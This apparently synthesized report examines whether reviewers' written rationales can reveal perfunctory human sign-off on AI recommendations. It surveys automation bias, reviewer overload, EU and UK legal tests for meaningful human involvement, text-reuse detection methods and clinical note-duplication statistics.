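# Detecting perfunctory human oversight of AI from reviewers' written reasons

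## What is perfunctory oversight, and why look for it in written reasons?

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by a person with the authority to change what the system does or what results from it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who check an AI's answers to students, defines it in roughly this way. In offices, the system often recommends a decision and an employee approves or rejects it. Some organisations also require the employee to write down why. Oversight is perfunctory when the employee signs off without really examining the recommendation.

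Suppose a reviewer in a benefits office approves forty AI recommendations in a row and gives the reason "consistent with policy" each time. She may have opened every file, found nothing wrong and seen no point in varying the wording, or she may not have opened any of them. The log would look the same in both cases. This report is about whether reviewers' written reasons can ever show which one happened.

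The reason she typed is a *rationale*, the written reason a human reviewer gives for accepting, changing or rejecting an AI output. A *perfunctory review* is one in which the person signs off without examining the case closely enough to notice a reason to decide otherwise. In an *engaged review*, the person examines the case and could have decided differently because of what they found. The difference between the two lies in what the reviewer would have done had the AI been wrong, which it usually was not. When the AI is right, engaged and perfunctory reviewers both approve its output.

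An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. *Independent judgement* is a view the reviewer formed from the evidence and not from the AI's argument. This is a stricter standard than engagement. Someone who reads the AI's explanation, checks each step against the file and agrees with it is engaged, but their judgement is not independent, because the AI's explanation determined what they looked at. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, people can assess a system effectively only if they are able to judge at least partly independently of it.

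*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show how often they made errors, but it does suggest that reviewers can show the bias without being idle or cynical, since these clinicians were reading scans for a study.

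### Thin and rich, perfunctory and engaged

A rationale can be thin or rich, and the review behind it can be perfunctory or engaged, which gives four combinations.

| | Perfunctory review | Engaged review |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin rationale** | "Consistent with policy", file unopened | "Consistent with policy", file read and nothing wrong in it |
| **Rich rationale** | A fluent paragraph taken from a template or from the AI's own summary | A paragraph on what the reviewer checked and what it showed |

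Perfunctory oversight is hard to detect from written reasons because some careful reviewers write little and some careless ones write well. A word count therefore can't reliably tell them apart.

Careful reviewers have ordinary reasons to be brief. Most cases in a working queue are easy and need little explanation, the form may have only one short box, and experienced reviewers with more files waiting write concisely. A detector that treats brief rationales as evidence of neglect will flag these reviewers too. Its *false positive rate* is the share of engaged reviews that it wrongly flags as perfunctory. A wrongly flagged reviewer may face a disciplinary meeting, or she may learn to pad her rationales, which makes later detection harder.

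A careless reviewer who writes a good reason does more damage than one who writes little, because the file then contains evidence of an examination that never took place. Good text takes little effort to produce. The reviewer can copy the AI's explanation from the screen, paste in last week's entry, or ask a chatbot for a new paragraph. Clinicians who copy old notes into new ones raise the same question of whether the text reflects a real examination. If the applicant later complains, the good paragraph will serve the organisation better than a short, honest entry would. Some organisations ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, so they have no text for the cases where the reviewer agrees, which is where most perfunctory review happens.

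### Why the approval rate does not settle it

Approval rates alone, without the written reasons, can't show whether a review is perfunctory unless you know how often the AI errs. A careful reviewer will approve most of a good system's outputs. If the system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and its errors fall at random, a reviewer who catches every error still has about a 45% chance of approving forty cases in a row (0.98^40). If the system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the chance drops to about 1.5%, and forty straight approvals start to look suspicious. Many organisations have no source for the AI's error rate except their reviewers.

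*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on reviewers overwhelmed by AI-assisted submissions, gives notation that makes the circularity clear. Let V be the number of outputs under review, p the probability that an output contains an error, and d the probability that the reviewer detects it. The organisation sees V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors will correct 180 and miss 20, while reviewers who catch 10% will correct 20 and miss 180. But the diligent reviewers would also make about 20 corrections if the AI had made only 22 errors. A low number of overrides can therefore mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive, and the less carefully they review, the more accurate the AI appears.

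According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, the British data protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions might legally count as automated. The ICO was right to combine the two conditions, because routine agreement is a reason to check whether a review was perfunctory, but other evidence is needed to establish that it was.

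Besides reading written reasons, organisations can measure how reviewers behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, dwell time, escalation rate, override rate and the detection rate for seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. All of these are worth tracking, but dwell time only shows how long a file was open, and the reviewer may not have been reading it. Seeded errors come closest to testing what a reviewer would do if the AI were wrong, but the results describe the reviewer's general habits, while an applicant wants to know how their own file was reviewed.

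The main reason to examine a reviewer's written rationale is that it is tied to a specific file. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that high-stakes systems include justification fields that operators complete in their own words. Their paper is a perspective piece and presents no new data on whether reviewers who fill in these fields check more carefully. Evidence from real workplaces is scarce in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes a literature split between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and high-level conceptual argument, with research on how people oversee AI in practice only beginning.

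### Nominal review and overload

Several papers from 2026 distinguish review in name from review in substance, in different terms. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a survey of 122 studies on accountability for language models, contrast ceremonial sign-off with substantive review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses the standard distinction between a human *in the loop*, who must approve each decision before it goes out, and a human *on the loop*, who watches a running system and can step in. It argues that a person in the loop who merely rubber-stamps provides no meaningful oversight, and that a person on the loop who is really able to monitor the system may do better. Organisations often assume the reverse, that requiring a signature on every case is the safest arrangement.

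*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* takes the strongest position, arguing that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". That seems slightly overstated, since even a bored reviewer may question a housing payment of ten million pounds, and engagement surely comes in degrees. But the papers agree that a signature alone proves nothing, and research has so far offered little else as evidence of oversight. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that authors invoke human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule, and that the governance literature does not measure oversight at all.

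Overload is very often the reason substantive review becomes ceremonial. Naito expresses the limit as an inequality, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. In the benefits office, forty files at twelve minutes each need eight hours. If the reviewer has two hours, the ratio of capacity to load is 0.25, and either thirty files go unread or every file gets three minutes. Detection falls in both cases. Naito argues that when the overload persists, oversight becomes nominal, regardless of how the procedure manual describes it.

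The best evidence Naito cites comes from patent offices and doesn't involve AI. Patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. So approval rates can rise simply because examiners have less time. The wider model has weaker support. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and confines the argument to fields where anyone may submit, such as patents, court filings and peer review. The argument doesn't cover a hospital whose own caseload sets the volume, and such a hospital may well keep pace by hiring. Where load does grow freely, at 30% a year, a one-off doubling of capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

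A more accurate AI does not necessarily improve oversight. Naito points out that reviewers check less when errors are rare, and that they miss rare errors disproportionately often. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead proposes a hard limit on the load a reviewer can sustain. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organization slows the system down, pauses less important AI agents or adds staff. Anyone who reads rationales for signs of neglect should also want to know the reviewer's load and limit, because forty rationales written in twenty minutes are poor evidence that the reviewer examined forty cases, even if the rationales are well written.

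### Who has to show that the review was real

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The main provision, given in consolidated form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

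Most of this concerns what a reviewer is equipped to do. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes, the law requires a human who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. A company could train its staff and give them an override button, yet still collect approvals for cases nobody read. Whether a court would call that effective oversight is an open question. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause it. Article 14 requires actual checking in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. Neither article requires the reviewer to give a rationale.

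These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues still give, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days earlier, postponed them. Its recitals attribute the change to delays in technical standards and national enforcement bodies. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until late 2027, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real.

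An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts decisions with significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator used it to fine Uber €825 million. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, and Uber said it would appeal. A company that adds a reviewer in response to such a case will have to show that the reviewer actually reviews the decisions.

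Rules that Colorado adopted in November 2026 presume that an AI score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score. The AI therefore still counts as an influence when a human signs the decision and, apparently, even when that person reads carefully. The presumption casts doubt on whether the reviewer judged independently, which even an engaged reviewer may fail to do.

The test that bears most directly on perfunctory review is in UK law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) rewrote the automated-decision rules in the UK's version of the GDPR, with the main provisions in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention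 and contest the outcome. So if the forty approvals involved no meaningful review, the benefits office has been making automated decisions all along, quite possibly without those safeguards. The same section sets a far weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" as long as the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if the reviewer never opens a file.

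The Act does not define "meaningful". It tells organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers specify cases by regulation. The fullest interpretation so far is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making. It expects the human to review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take into account the relevant data and factors. An organisation can document the influence, authority and training with job descriptions and course certificates, but these don't show whether the person reviewed the decision and weighed the data in a particular case. The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria every time, and it rejects ad hoc spot checks because the unchecked decisions would have had no meaningful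 human involvement.

The draft may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO has reason to continue the work. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions.

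One sentence in the draft also instructs organisations to record how the human was involved in each decision, but it doesn't specify what form the record should take. A written rationale is the obvious candidate. However, a reviewer could nominally meet the instruction by writing "consistent with policy" forty times, or by pasting in forty polished paragraphs from the AI.

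## How can software tell that a text has been reused?

*Text reuse* occurs when a new text repeats wording from an earlier one, through copying, a template or habit. A reviewer reuses text by typing the same three words forty times or by pasting in forty paragraphs from the AI. Software can detect much of this reuse with methods that engineers first built to find duplicate web pages, plagiarised papers and related genes. The methods differ mainly in how much rewording they tolerate. Length also matters, because some methods that work well on a three-page hospital note find nothing in a two-sentence rationale.

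Two short rationales illustrate these differences. Rationale A is "Reviewed the recommendation and supporting documents. The decision is consistent with policy." Rationale B is the same but with "denial" in place of "decision". Anyone who read both would suspect a common source.

### Exact duplicates

The simplest program looks for identical texts. It converts each text to lowercase and removes punctuation and formatting, so that "Consistent with policy." and "consistent with policy" become the same string. It then computes a hash for each text, a short number that depends only on the wording, and counts how often each hash occurs. This may be the most useful test for short rationales, because people who write out of habit tend to write exactly the same thing.

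A and B get different hashes, so the program treats them as unrelated. How much reuse it misses this way depends on the material. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* describes a run on 30 million web pages that sorted 12.3 million of them into clusters of close resemblance. Of these, 5.3 million were in clusters that contained only identical pages. The other 7 million were in clusters that mixed exact copies with near-copies, and a search for exact duplicates would have found only part of each cluster.

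### Shared runs of words

To catch near-copies, software splits each text into *n-grams*, or *shingles*, which are runs of n adjacent words. A has twelve words and therefore ten 3-grams, starting with "reviewed the recommendation" and "the recommendation and". B also has ten, and the two texts share seven of them because the changed word falls in the other three.

*Jaccard similarity*, which Broder calls resemblance, is the number of n-grams two texts share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either:

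J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B have 13 distinct 3-grams between them, the seven they share and three more in each, so J = 7/13 = 0.54. *Containment* divides by the n-grams of one text only:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

This gives 7/10 = 0.70. When the two texts differ greatly in length, containment is the better measure. Suppose a reviewer's entire reason is a twelve-word sentence copied from a 200-word AI explanation. All ten of its 3-grams appear among the explanation's 198, so containment is 1. The Jaccard similarity is only 10/198, or about 0.05, which would suggest that the texts are unrelated.

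The result depends heavily on n, because changing one word alters up to n of the n-grams.

| Length of run (n) | Distinct n-grams in each text | Shared by A and B | Jaccard similarity | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Long runs of words rarely match by accident, so researchers who study long documents prefer them. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (Citron and Ginsparg, 2014) compared about 757,000 research articles using runs of seven words, so that stock phrases such as "this article is organized as follows" would not count. Short runs can still match after small edits, but they match by accident far more often. Three words seems a reasonable length for rationales of a dozen words, provided the office also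 knows how much overlap unrelated rationales normally have, since many reviewers may use a three-word phrase such as "consistent with policy".

Two texts can have a Jaccard similarity of 1 without being identical. Broder gives examples of texts with the same set of n-grams in a different order. Resemblance also isn't transitive. If a reviewer writes each rationale by changing a few words of the previous one, consecutive rationales will look nearly the same, but the first and the hundredth may have little in common. Software that compares new rationales only with an old reference sample would miss this reuse.

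### Searching large collections

Comparing every text with every other becomes slow as a collection grows. In a Stanford lecture on finding similar items, from the course *CS246*, Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents make about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year. At the same rate, an office with 10,000 rationales could compare all of its roughly 50 million pairs in less than a minute. Most organisations can therefore compare everything directly, and only a national agency or a large hospital system needs the shortcuts below.

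*MinHash* replaces each text with a short signature. The software gives every possible n-gram a random number and records the smallest number that occurs in each text. The probability that two texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. In the example, the lowest-numbered of the 13 distinct 3-grams is equally likely to be any of them, and the two minima agree only if it is one of the seven that A and B share. The chance is 7/13. The software repeats this with s different random numberings, and the share of them on which the minima agree is an estimate of J. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

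√( J(1 − J) / s )

With J = 0.54 and s = 100, this error is about 0.05. Doubling s to 200 reduces it to 0.035. The error is greatest when J is near 0.5, as it is for A and B. Broder, who uses a slightly different version that keeps the s smallest values from a single numbering, considers 100 samples reasonable in practice and 200 more than enough. He also warns that sampled estimates of containment are unreliable when a very short document is compared with a much longer one. This is often the case with a rationale and an AI report, but the rationale has so few n-grams that there is no reason to sample them.

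Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of pairs. *Locality-sensitive hashing* does that by picking out the pairs worth comparing. The software divides each signature into b bands of r values and examines a pair only if the two signatures agree completely in at least one band. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

For 20 bands of five values, Leskovec gives the probability that a pair will be compared as 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.8, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.047 at 0.3. A and B, at 0.54, would have a 60% chance of being compared, so an office that used these settings would miss four in ten pairs like them without knowing it. With 50 bands of two values, it would compare nearly all such pairs, but also about 40% of the pairs whose similarity is only 0.1.

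*Winnowing*, by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, describes a related shortcut of the same name for finding even small copied passages in large sets of documents. The software hashes every run of k units, slides a window of w hashes along the results and keeps at least one hash from each window. This guarantees that it will detect any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 units. Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues adapted the method to search 284,834 research papers for plagiarism, using runs of seven words and a guaranteed detection length of twelve words. Their version takes its runs from within sentences and ignores sentences of fewer than seven words. It would ignore A entirely, because each sentence in A has six words.

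### Edit distance and alignment

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Software converts it into a similarity by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Turning A into B takes one substitution in twelve words, so their similarity is 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.92. This is probably closer to a reader's impression than the 0.54 from 3-grams.

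Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare genes, works in much the same way. It lines up two sequences so that as many elements as possible match, leaving gaps where one has extra material. It is sensitive to word order, unlike a count of shared words. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) compares two clinical sentences that differ only in the position of the word "acute". The sentences score 100% on shared words but 73% on alignment.

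Measures that are sensitive to order can also mislead. If a reviewer swaps the two sentences of A, the edit similarity falls from 1 to 0, because turning one version into the other takes twelve edits. The 3-gram Jaccard similarity falls only to 0.67. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues describe this problem in *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts*, where the sections of medical notes appear in different orders. Global alignment, which matches two notes from beginning to end, grossly underestimates how much such notes share. Local alignment finds the matching passages but gives no score for the note as a whole.

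The researchers' method slides a five-word window along one text, finds the best match for each position anywhere in the other text, and averages the results. They tested it on 250 pairs of sentences for which two physicians had rated how much of the information in one sentence was also in the other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the physicians' ratings, compared with 0.76 for global alignment. This rose to 0.82 when the researchers also removed common words and treated different forms of a word as the same. With four-word windows the correlation was 0.83, and with ten-word windows it was 0.80. The best version came close to the physicians' agreement with each other, which was a correlation of 0.87. The test used single sentences, which makes it more relevant to short rationales than most work on clinical notes.

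Alignment is also slow. Cohen and colleagues describe it as accurate but computationally demanding. To remove near-duplicates from a collection of 8,557 notes, they instead wrote a fingerprinting program, which finished in six minutes.

### The ten-word window

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, used n-grams to measure duplication in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The procedure is simple enough for an office to copy:

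1. The program splits a patient's notes into words and compares each note with the earlier ones.
2. It takes the first ten words of a note and checks whether the same ten words, in the same order, occurred in any earlier note about that patient or earlier in the same note.
3. If they did, it marks all ten as duplicated.
4. It moves forward by one word and checks the next ten, until it reaches the end of the note.
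5. It divides the number of marked words by the total number of words.

A word counts as duplicated if any ten-word window containing it has occurred before. Because the windows overlap, the program can mark a whole copied passage and nothing else. If a doctor pastes 16 words into a new paragraph, seven windows fit entirely inside them, and together these windows cover exactly those 16 words.

The program assumed that duplicated text came from the most recent earlier note with the same wording, and checked whether the two notes had the same author. This is a guess, because the author may have copied from an older note, or two doctors may have used the same template, which would look like copying between them.

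Steinkamp and colleagues chose this method over sequence alignment, noting that a run of ten words is relatively unlikely to recur unless someone has copied it. Alignment's weaknesses probably also mattered a good deal, since doctors reorder sections and the collection held 33 billion words. About half of those words were duplicates. The researchers consider this an underestimate because the method finds only exact copies, not summaries or paraphrases. Even light editing can defeat it. If someone copies 19 words and changes the tenth, nine unchanged words remain on either side and no ten-word window matches.

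This is a serious problem for short rationales. A and B each have three 10-grams, and all three contain the changed word, so the program would report no duplication between them. It would also report none among forty entries of "consistent with policy", because a three-word text contains no 10-gram. The rule suits longer texts. The median note in the Pennsylvania data had 62 words, and the median physician's note had 294. An office that adapts the procedure should use a shorter window and compare any text shorter than the window as a whole. It should also search the reviewer's earlier rationales. Steinkamp and colleagues searched one patient's record, but an applicant for benefits may have only one rationale on file, and the repetition will appear in the reviewer's record.

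### Paraphrase

Suppose a third rationale reads "I checked the papers behind this refusal and it follows the rules." It means roughly the same as B, but the only words they share are "the" and "and". Every method described so far would treat the two as unrelated.

*TF-IDF*, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, goes part of the way. It ignores word order and gives more weight to rare words. A word's weight in a text is

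tf × log(N / df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. Each text becomes a list of weights. The software compares two lists by their cosine, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when the texts have no weighted words in common. TF-IDF tolerates reordering and padding, but "refusal" and "denial" remain different words.

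The weighting can also fail when every rationale in a collection is identical. If all forty are "consistent with policy", each word occurs in every text, so log(N/df) is log(1), or 0. Every weight is then 0, which leaves the cosine undefined. Some software adjusts the formula to avoid this. An office can also calculate the weights from a broader collection, such as rationales from several departments.

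*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* combines TF-IDF with a cruder measure, the *compression ratio*, which is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. Repetitive text shrinks more, so its ratio is lower. The study applied this within individual notes, but an office could compress a month of one reviewer's rationales as a single file. The ratio would give one rough figure for how repetitive the rationales are, without requiring a choice of n, but it would not show which entries were alike.

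Comparing *embeddings* comes closest to comparing meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, or for each word in its context, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This method would very probably connect B with its paraphrase, but it would also connect rationales by two people who read the same file and independently reached the same conclusion for the same reason.

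Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, give an idea of how large this problem is. Six emergency physicians typed discharge notes for 50 cases without AI help. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases by editing AI drafts. The researchers compared each edited note with the AI draft and with the same physician's unaided note. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the unaided note. On BERTScore, which uses embeddings, they scored 0.97 and 0.93.

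Two notes by the same doctor on the same patient had a BERTScore of 0.93 even when she wrote the first without the AI, although a score that high looks like near-certain copying. Edited AI text made a difference of only 0.04 on this measure, compared with 0.14 on the measure of wording. An office that wants to use embeddings needs a similar baseline before it sets a threshold. The averages also hide differences between physicians. For one of the six, the edited notes were no closer to the AI's draft than to her own earlier notes on either measure.

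Adding meaning to a word-based method does not always help. In a later study, *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (2017), Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues tried to separate new information from repetition in hospital notes. A model based on pairs of words found 85% of the new information. Adding a measure of how closely medical terms are related raised this to 87% but produced more false alarms, and the overall score barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. Their windowed alignment had also gained almost nothing from synonyms. Both results come from medical dictionaries and older software. Current language models may do better, but this would need to be tested.

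### Provenance data

These methods infer copying from the finished text. *Provenance data*, a log of how each piece of text entered a document, records copying as it happens. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, used such a log in an intensive care unit. The hospital's record system, Epic, assigns every character in a note to one of 12 categories by its source. The researchers grouped these categories into copied text, which the note's author pasted from elsewhere in the chart; templated text, which the software inserted; and direct text, which the author typed or dictated.

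If a reviewer pastes A into a new file and types "denial" over "decision", such a log will record 85 of the 91 characters as copied and six as typed. This method needs no threshold or value of n. It also works when the source is missing from the office's collection. Text pasted from a chatbot may match nothing on file, but if the input box records pasting, the log will show that the text arrived all at once.

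The log also misses some reused text and marks some original writing as copied. It records text as direct when a reviewer retypes the AI's sentence from the screen, or types "consistent with policy" from habit for the fortieth time. It records text as copied when a reviewer drafts a careful rationale in a word processor and pastes it into the form. Provenance data and text comparison therefore complement each other. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on AI analysis of notes in critical care, recommends that studies report both the similarity between consecutive notes, by the same author and across authors, and the share of each note that software filled in. It also recommends reporting the time between the clinical assessment and the signature, where the log allows. Most offices could record the same things in a rationale form, but they have to start before they need the data, because a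 log can't be reconstructed afterwards.

### Choosing the comparison text

Each similarity score measures how alike two texts are, so what a match means depends largely on the choice of the second text.

| Comparison text | What a close match can show | Ordinary reasons for a match |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own past rationales | She reuses her wording from case to case | Personal style, a run of similar cases |
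| Colleagues' rationales | Reviewers copy from each other or from a common source | Shared training, wording taken from the rules |
| The office template | How much of the rationale the reviewer added | The form requires the template |
| The AI's output on the same case | Her wording follows the AI's | Both describe the same facts |

The software should first compare each rationale with the form's template and remove any text they share. Otherwise, a sentence that the form inserts into every rationale, such as "I have reviewed the recommendation and the supporting documents", will inflate the measured similarity in the other three comparisons. Programs that check students' code for plagiarism can similarly ignore the starter code that every student received.

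Offices also have stock phrases that no template contains. Sorokina and colleagues handled such phrases in papers by ignoring any seven-word run that appeared in at least four papers with no authors in common. They found 429,258 such runs, and the most frequent, "this work was supported in part by", occurred in nearly 13,000 papers. An office could similarly ignore phrases that four or more reviewers use independently, though with shorter runs. This carries a risk that plagiarism detection doesn't, because if the whole office signs off cases with "consistent with policy", ignoring the phrase also removes the evidence that nobody writes anything specific. Reporting the share of stock wording separately would be wiser than discarding it.

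Software needs a more lenient threshold for text that reviewers reuse from their own past rationales than for text they reuse from other people's. In the articles that Citron and Ginsparg studied, authors reused their own text about ten times as often as text from papers they cited, and about a hundred times as often as text from papers they didn't cite. Citron and Ginsparg therefore set the threshold at 100 shared 7-grams (roughly 35 sentences) for reuse of an author's own work, and at 20 (roughly seven sentences) for reuse of someone else's. They wanted to establish what the community normally accepted before pointing to exceptions, partly so that they could give a principled answer to authors who said that everyone did it. They also calculated what fraction of each author's articles exceeded the threshold, and found that most authors rarely or never reused much text, while a minority did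 so habitually. An office would likewise learn more from the fraction of a reviewer's rationales that exceed a threshold than from her single worst match.

Comparing a rationale with the AI's output gives the *AI overlap*, the share of the rationale's wording or arguments that also appears in that output. For wording, the natural measure is the containment of the rationale in the AI's text. The result is ambiguous when a shared sentence also appears in the reviewer's earlier entries. If software follows Steinkamp and colleagues and attributes the sentence to the most recent match, it may credit the AI with wording that the reviewer has used for years. Dates help to settle this, because a phrase that she used before the office introduced the AI can't have come from it.

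### When the cases themselves are alike

Similar cases justify similar wording. If twelve applicants in a row miss the same deadline, a conscientious reviewer will write nearly the same sentence twelve times, and varied wording would be a reason for concern. A high similarity score is therefore informative only if the office knows how similar the cases were.

Cohen and colleagues aligned pairs of notes about patients with chronic kidney disease to measure how much their text overlapped. Two notes about the same patient overlapped by 29% on average, while two notes about different patients overlapped by only 2.9%, with a maximum of 8%. Since all the patients had the disease, the researchers concluded that copying most likely explained the difference, rather than clinical content. That conclusion goes a little too far, because two notes about one patient also share that person's history, medicines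 and test results. But the 2.9% suggests that a shared diagnosis alone produces very little shared wording. Benefit decisions may well overlap more, since reviewers often quote the rule they apply.

An office can correct for similar cases by calculating, for every pair of rationales, how similar the texts are and how similar the files are. It can calculate the similarity of the files with the same Jaccard formula, using recorded features such as the type of benefit, the ground for the decision, the household's circumstances and the documents supplied. If two files have eight distinct features between them and share six, their similarity is 0.75. The features should come from the application rather than the AI's summary, because a summary that overlooks a difference between two applicants would make their cases look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that the similarity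 of two cases is symmetric, while redundancy depends on which text one starts from. Jaccard similarity therefore suits this comparison better than containment, which is better for tracing a source.

Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each use very uniform language. The invented figures below show the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of rationales by the same person.

| | Files with the same ground for the decision | Files with different grounds |
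|---|---|---|
| Average of the other reviewers | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.58 |

On files with the same ground, Anna and Ben look equally repetitive, and both repeat themselves much more than their colleagues do. But when the ground changes, Anna's wording changes too, while Ben's hardly does. Anna has a standard sentence for each kind of case, so she must at least know which kind she is dealing with. Ben's rationales are so alike that he could swap them between files and they would read much the same.

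That last idea can serve as a statistical test, called a Mantel test. Forty rationales form 780 pairs, and the office calculates the correlation between text similarity and case similarity across them. It then assigns the rationales to the forty files at random and recalculates the correlation, perhaps a thousand times. If the real correlation is no higher than most of the random ones, the wording has no detectable connection with the cases. The shuffling is necessary because each rationale occurs in 39 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence.

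The test can't detect anything if all forty files are alike, and there is no correlation to calculate if all forty rationales are identical. A reviewer who reads every file and writes "consistent with policy" whenever she finds nothing wrong will also look like Ben. A reviewer who pastes in the AI's explanation each time will look better than Anna, because the AI's text changes with every case. Only a comparison with the AI's output, or a log of the pasting, would reveal the pasting.

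## How much of what clinicians write is copied or templated?

Clinical notes are probably the best-measured case of professionals reusing text at work. Clinicians have to write one for almost every encounter. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) covers two hospitals whose bylaws require a progress note on the patient's condition and treatment for every day of a stay. The software makes reuse easy, since an author can copy yesterday's note forward or let a template fill in the medications and test results. The record also keeps each signed note as a separate document, so researchers can compare notes years later to see which words recur. An office that has just begun to collect rationales has no comparable record, so medicine is its best guide to how much reuse is normal.

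### The Pennsylvania figures

The largest count comes from Steinkamp and colleagues, who ran their ten-word window over 104,456,653 notes about 1,960,689 patients, written between 2015 and 2020. They found that 16.5 billion words, or 50.1% of the total, repeated earlier text about the same patient.

Of the duplicated text, 54.1% matched an earlier note by the same author or an earlier passage in the same note. The other 45.9% matched a note by someone else, although shared templates may account for some of this.

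The share of duplicated text varied a good deal between types of note. It made up most of physicians' progress notes and nurses' plans of care, which have to be comprehensive and updated at least once a day. Notes about a single event, such as a phone call, a test result or an operation, contained much less. Between 30% and 70% of the text in physicians' notes was duplicated, yet physicians also contributed the most new text, because their notes were the longest. Duplication was more common in larger records and levelled off at close to 60% for patients with very many notes. A clinician could therefore look original or repetitive depending on which of her notes someone sampled.

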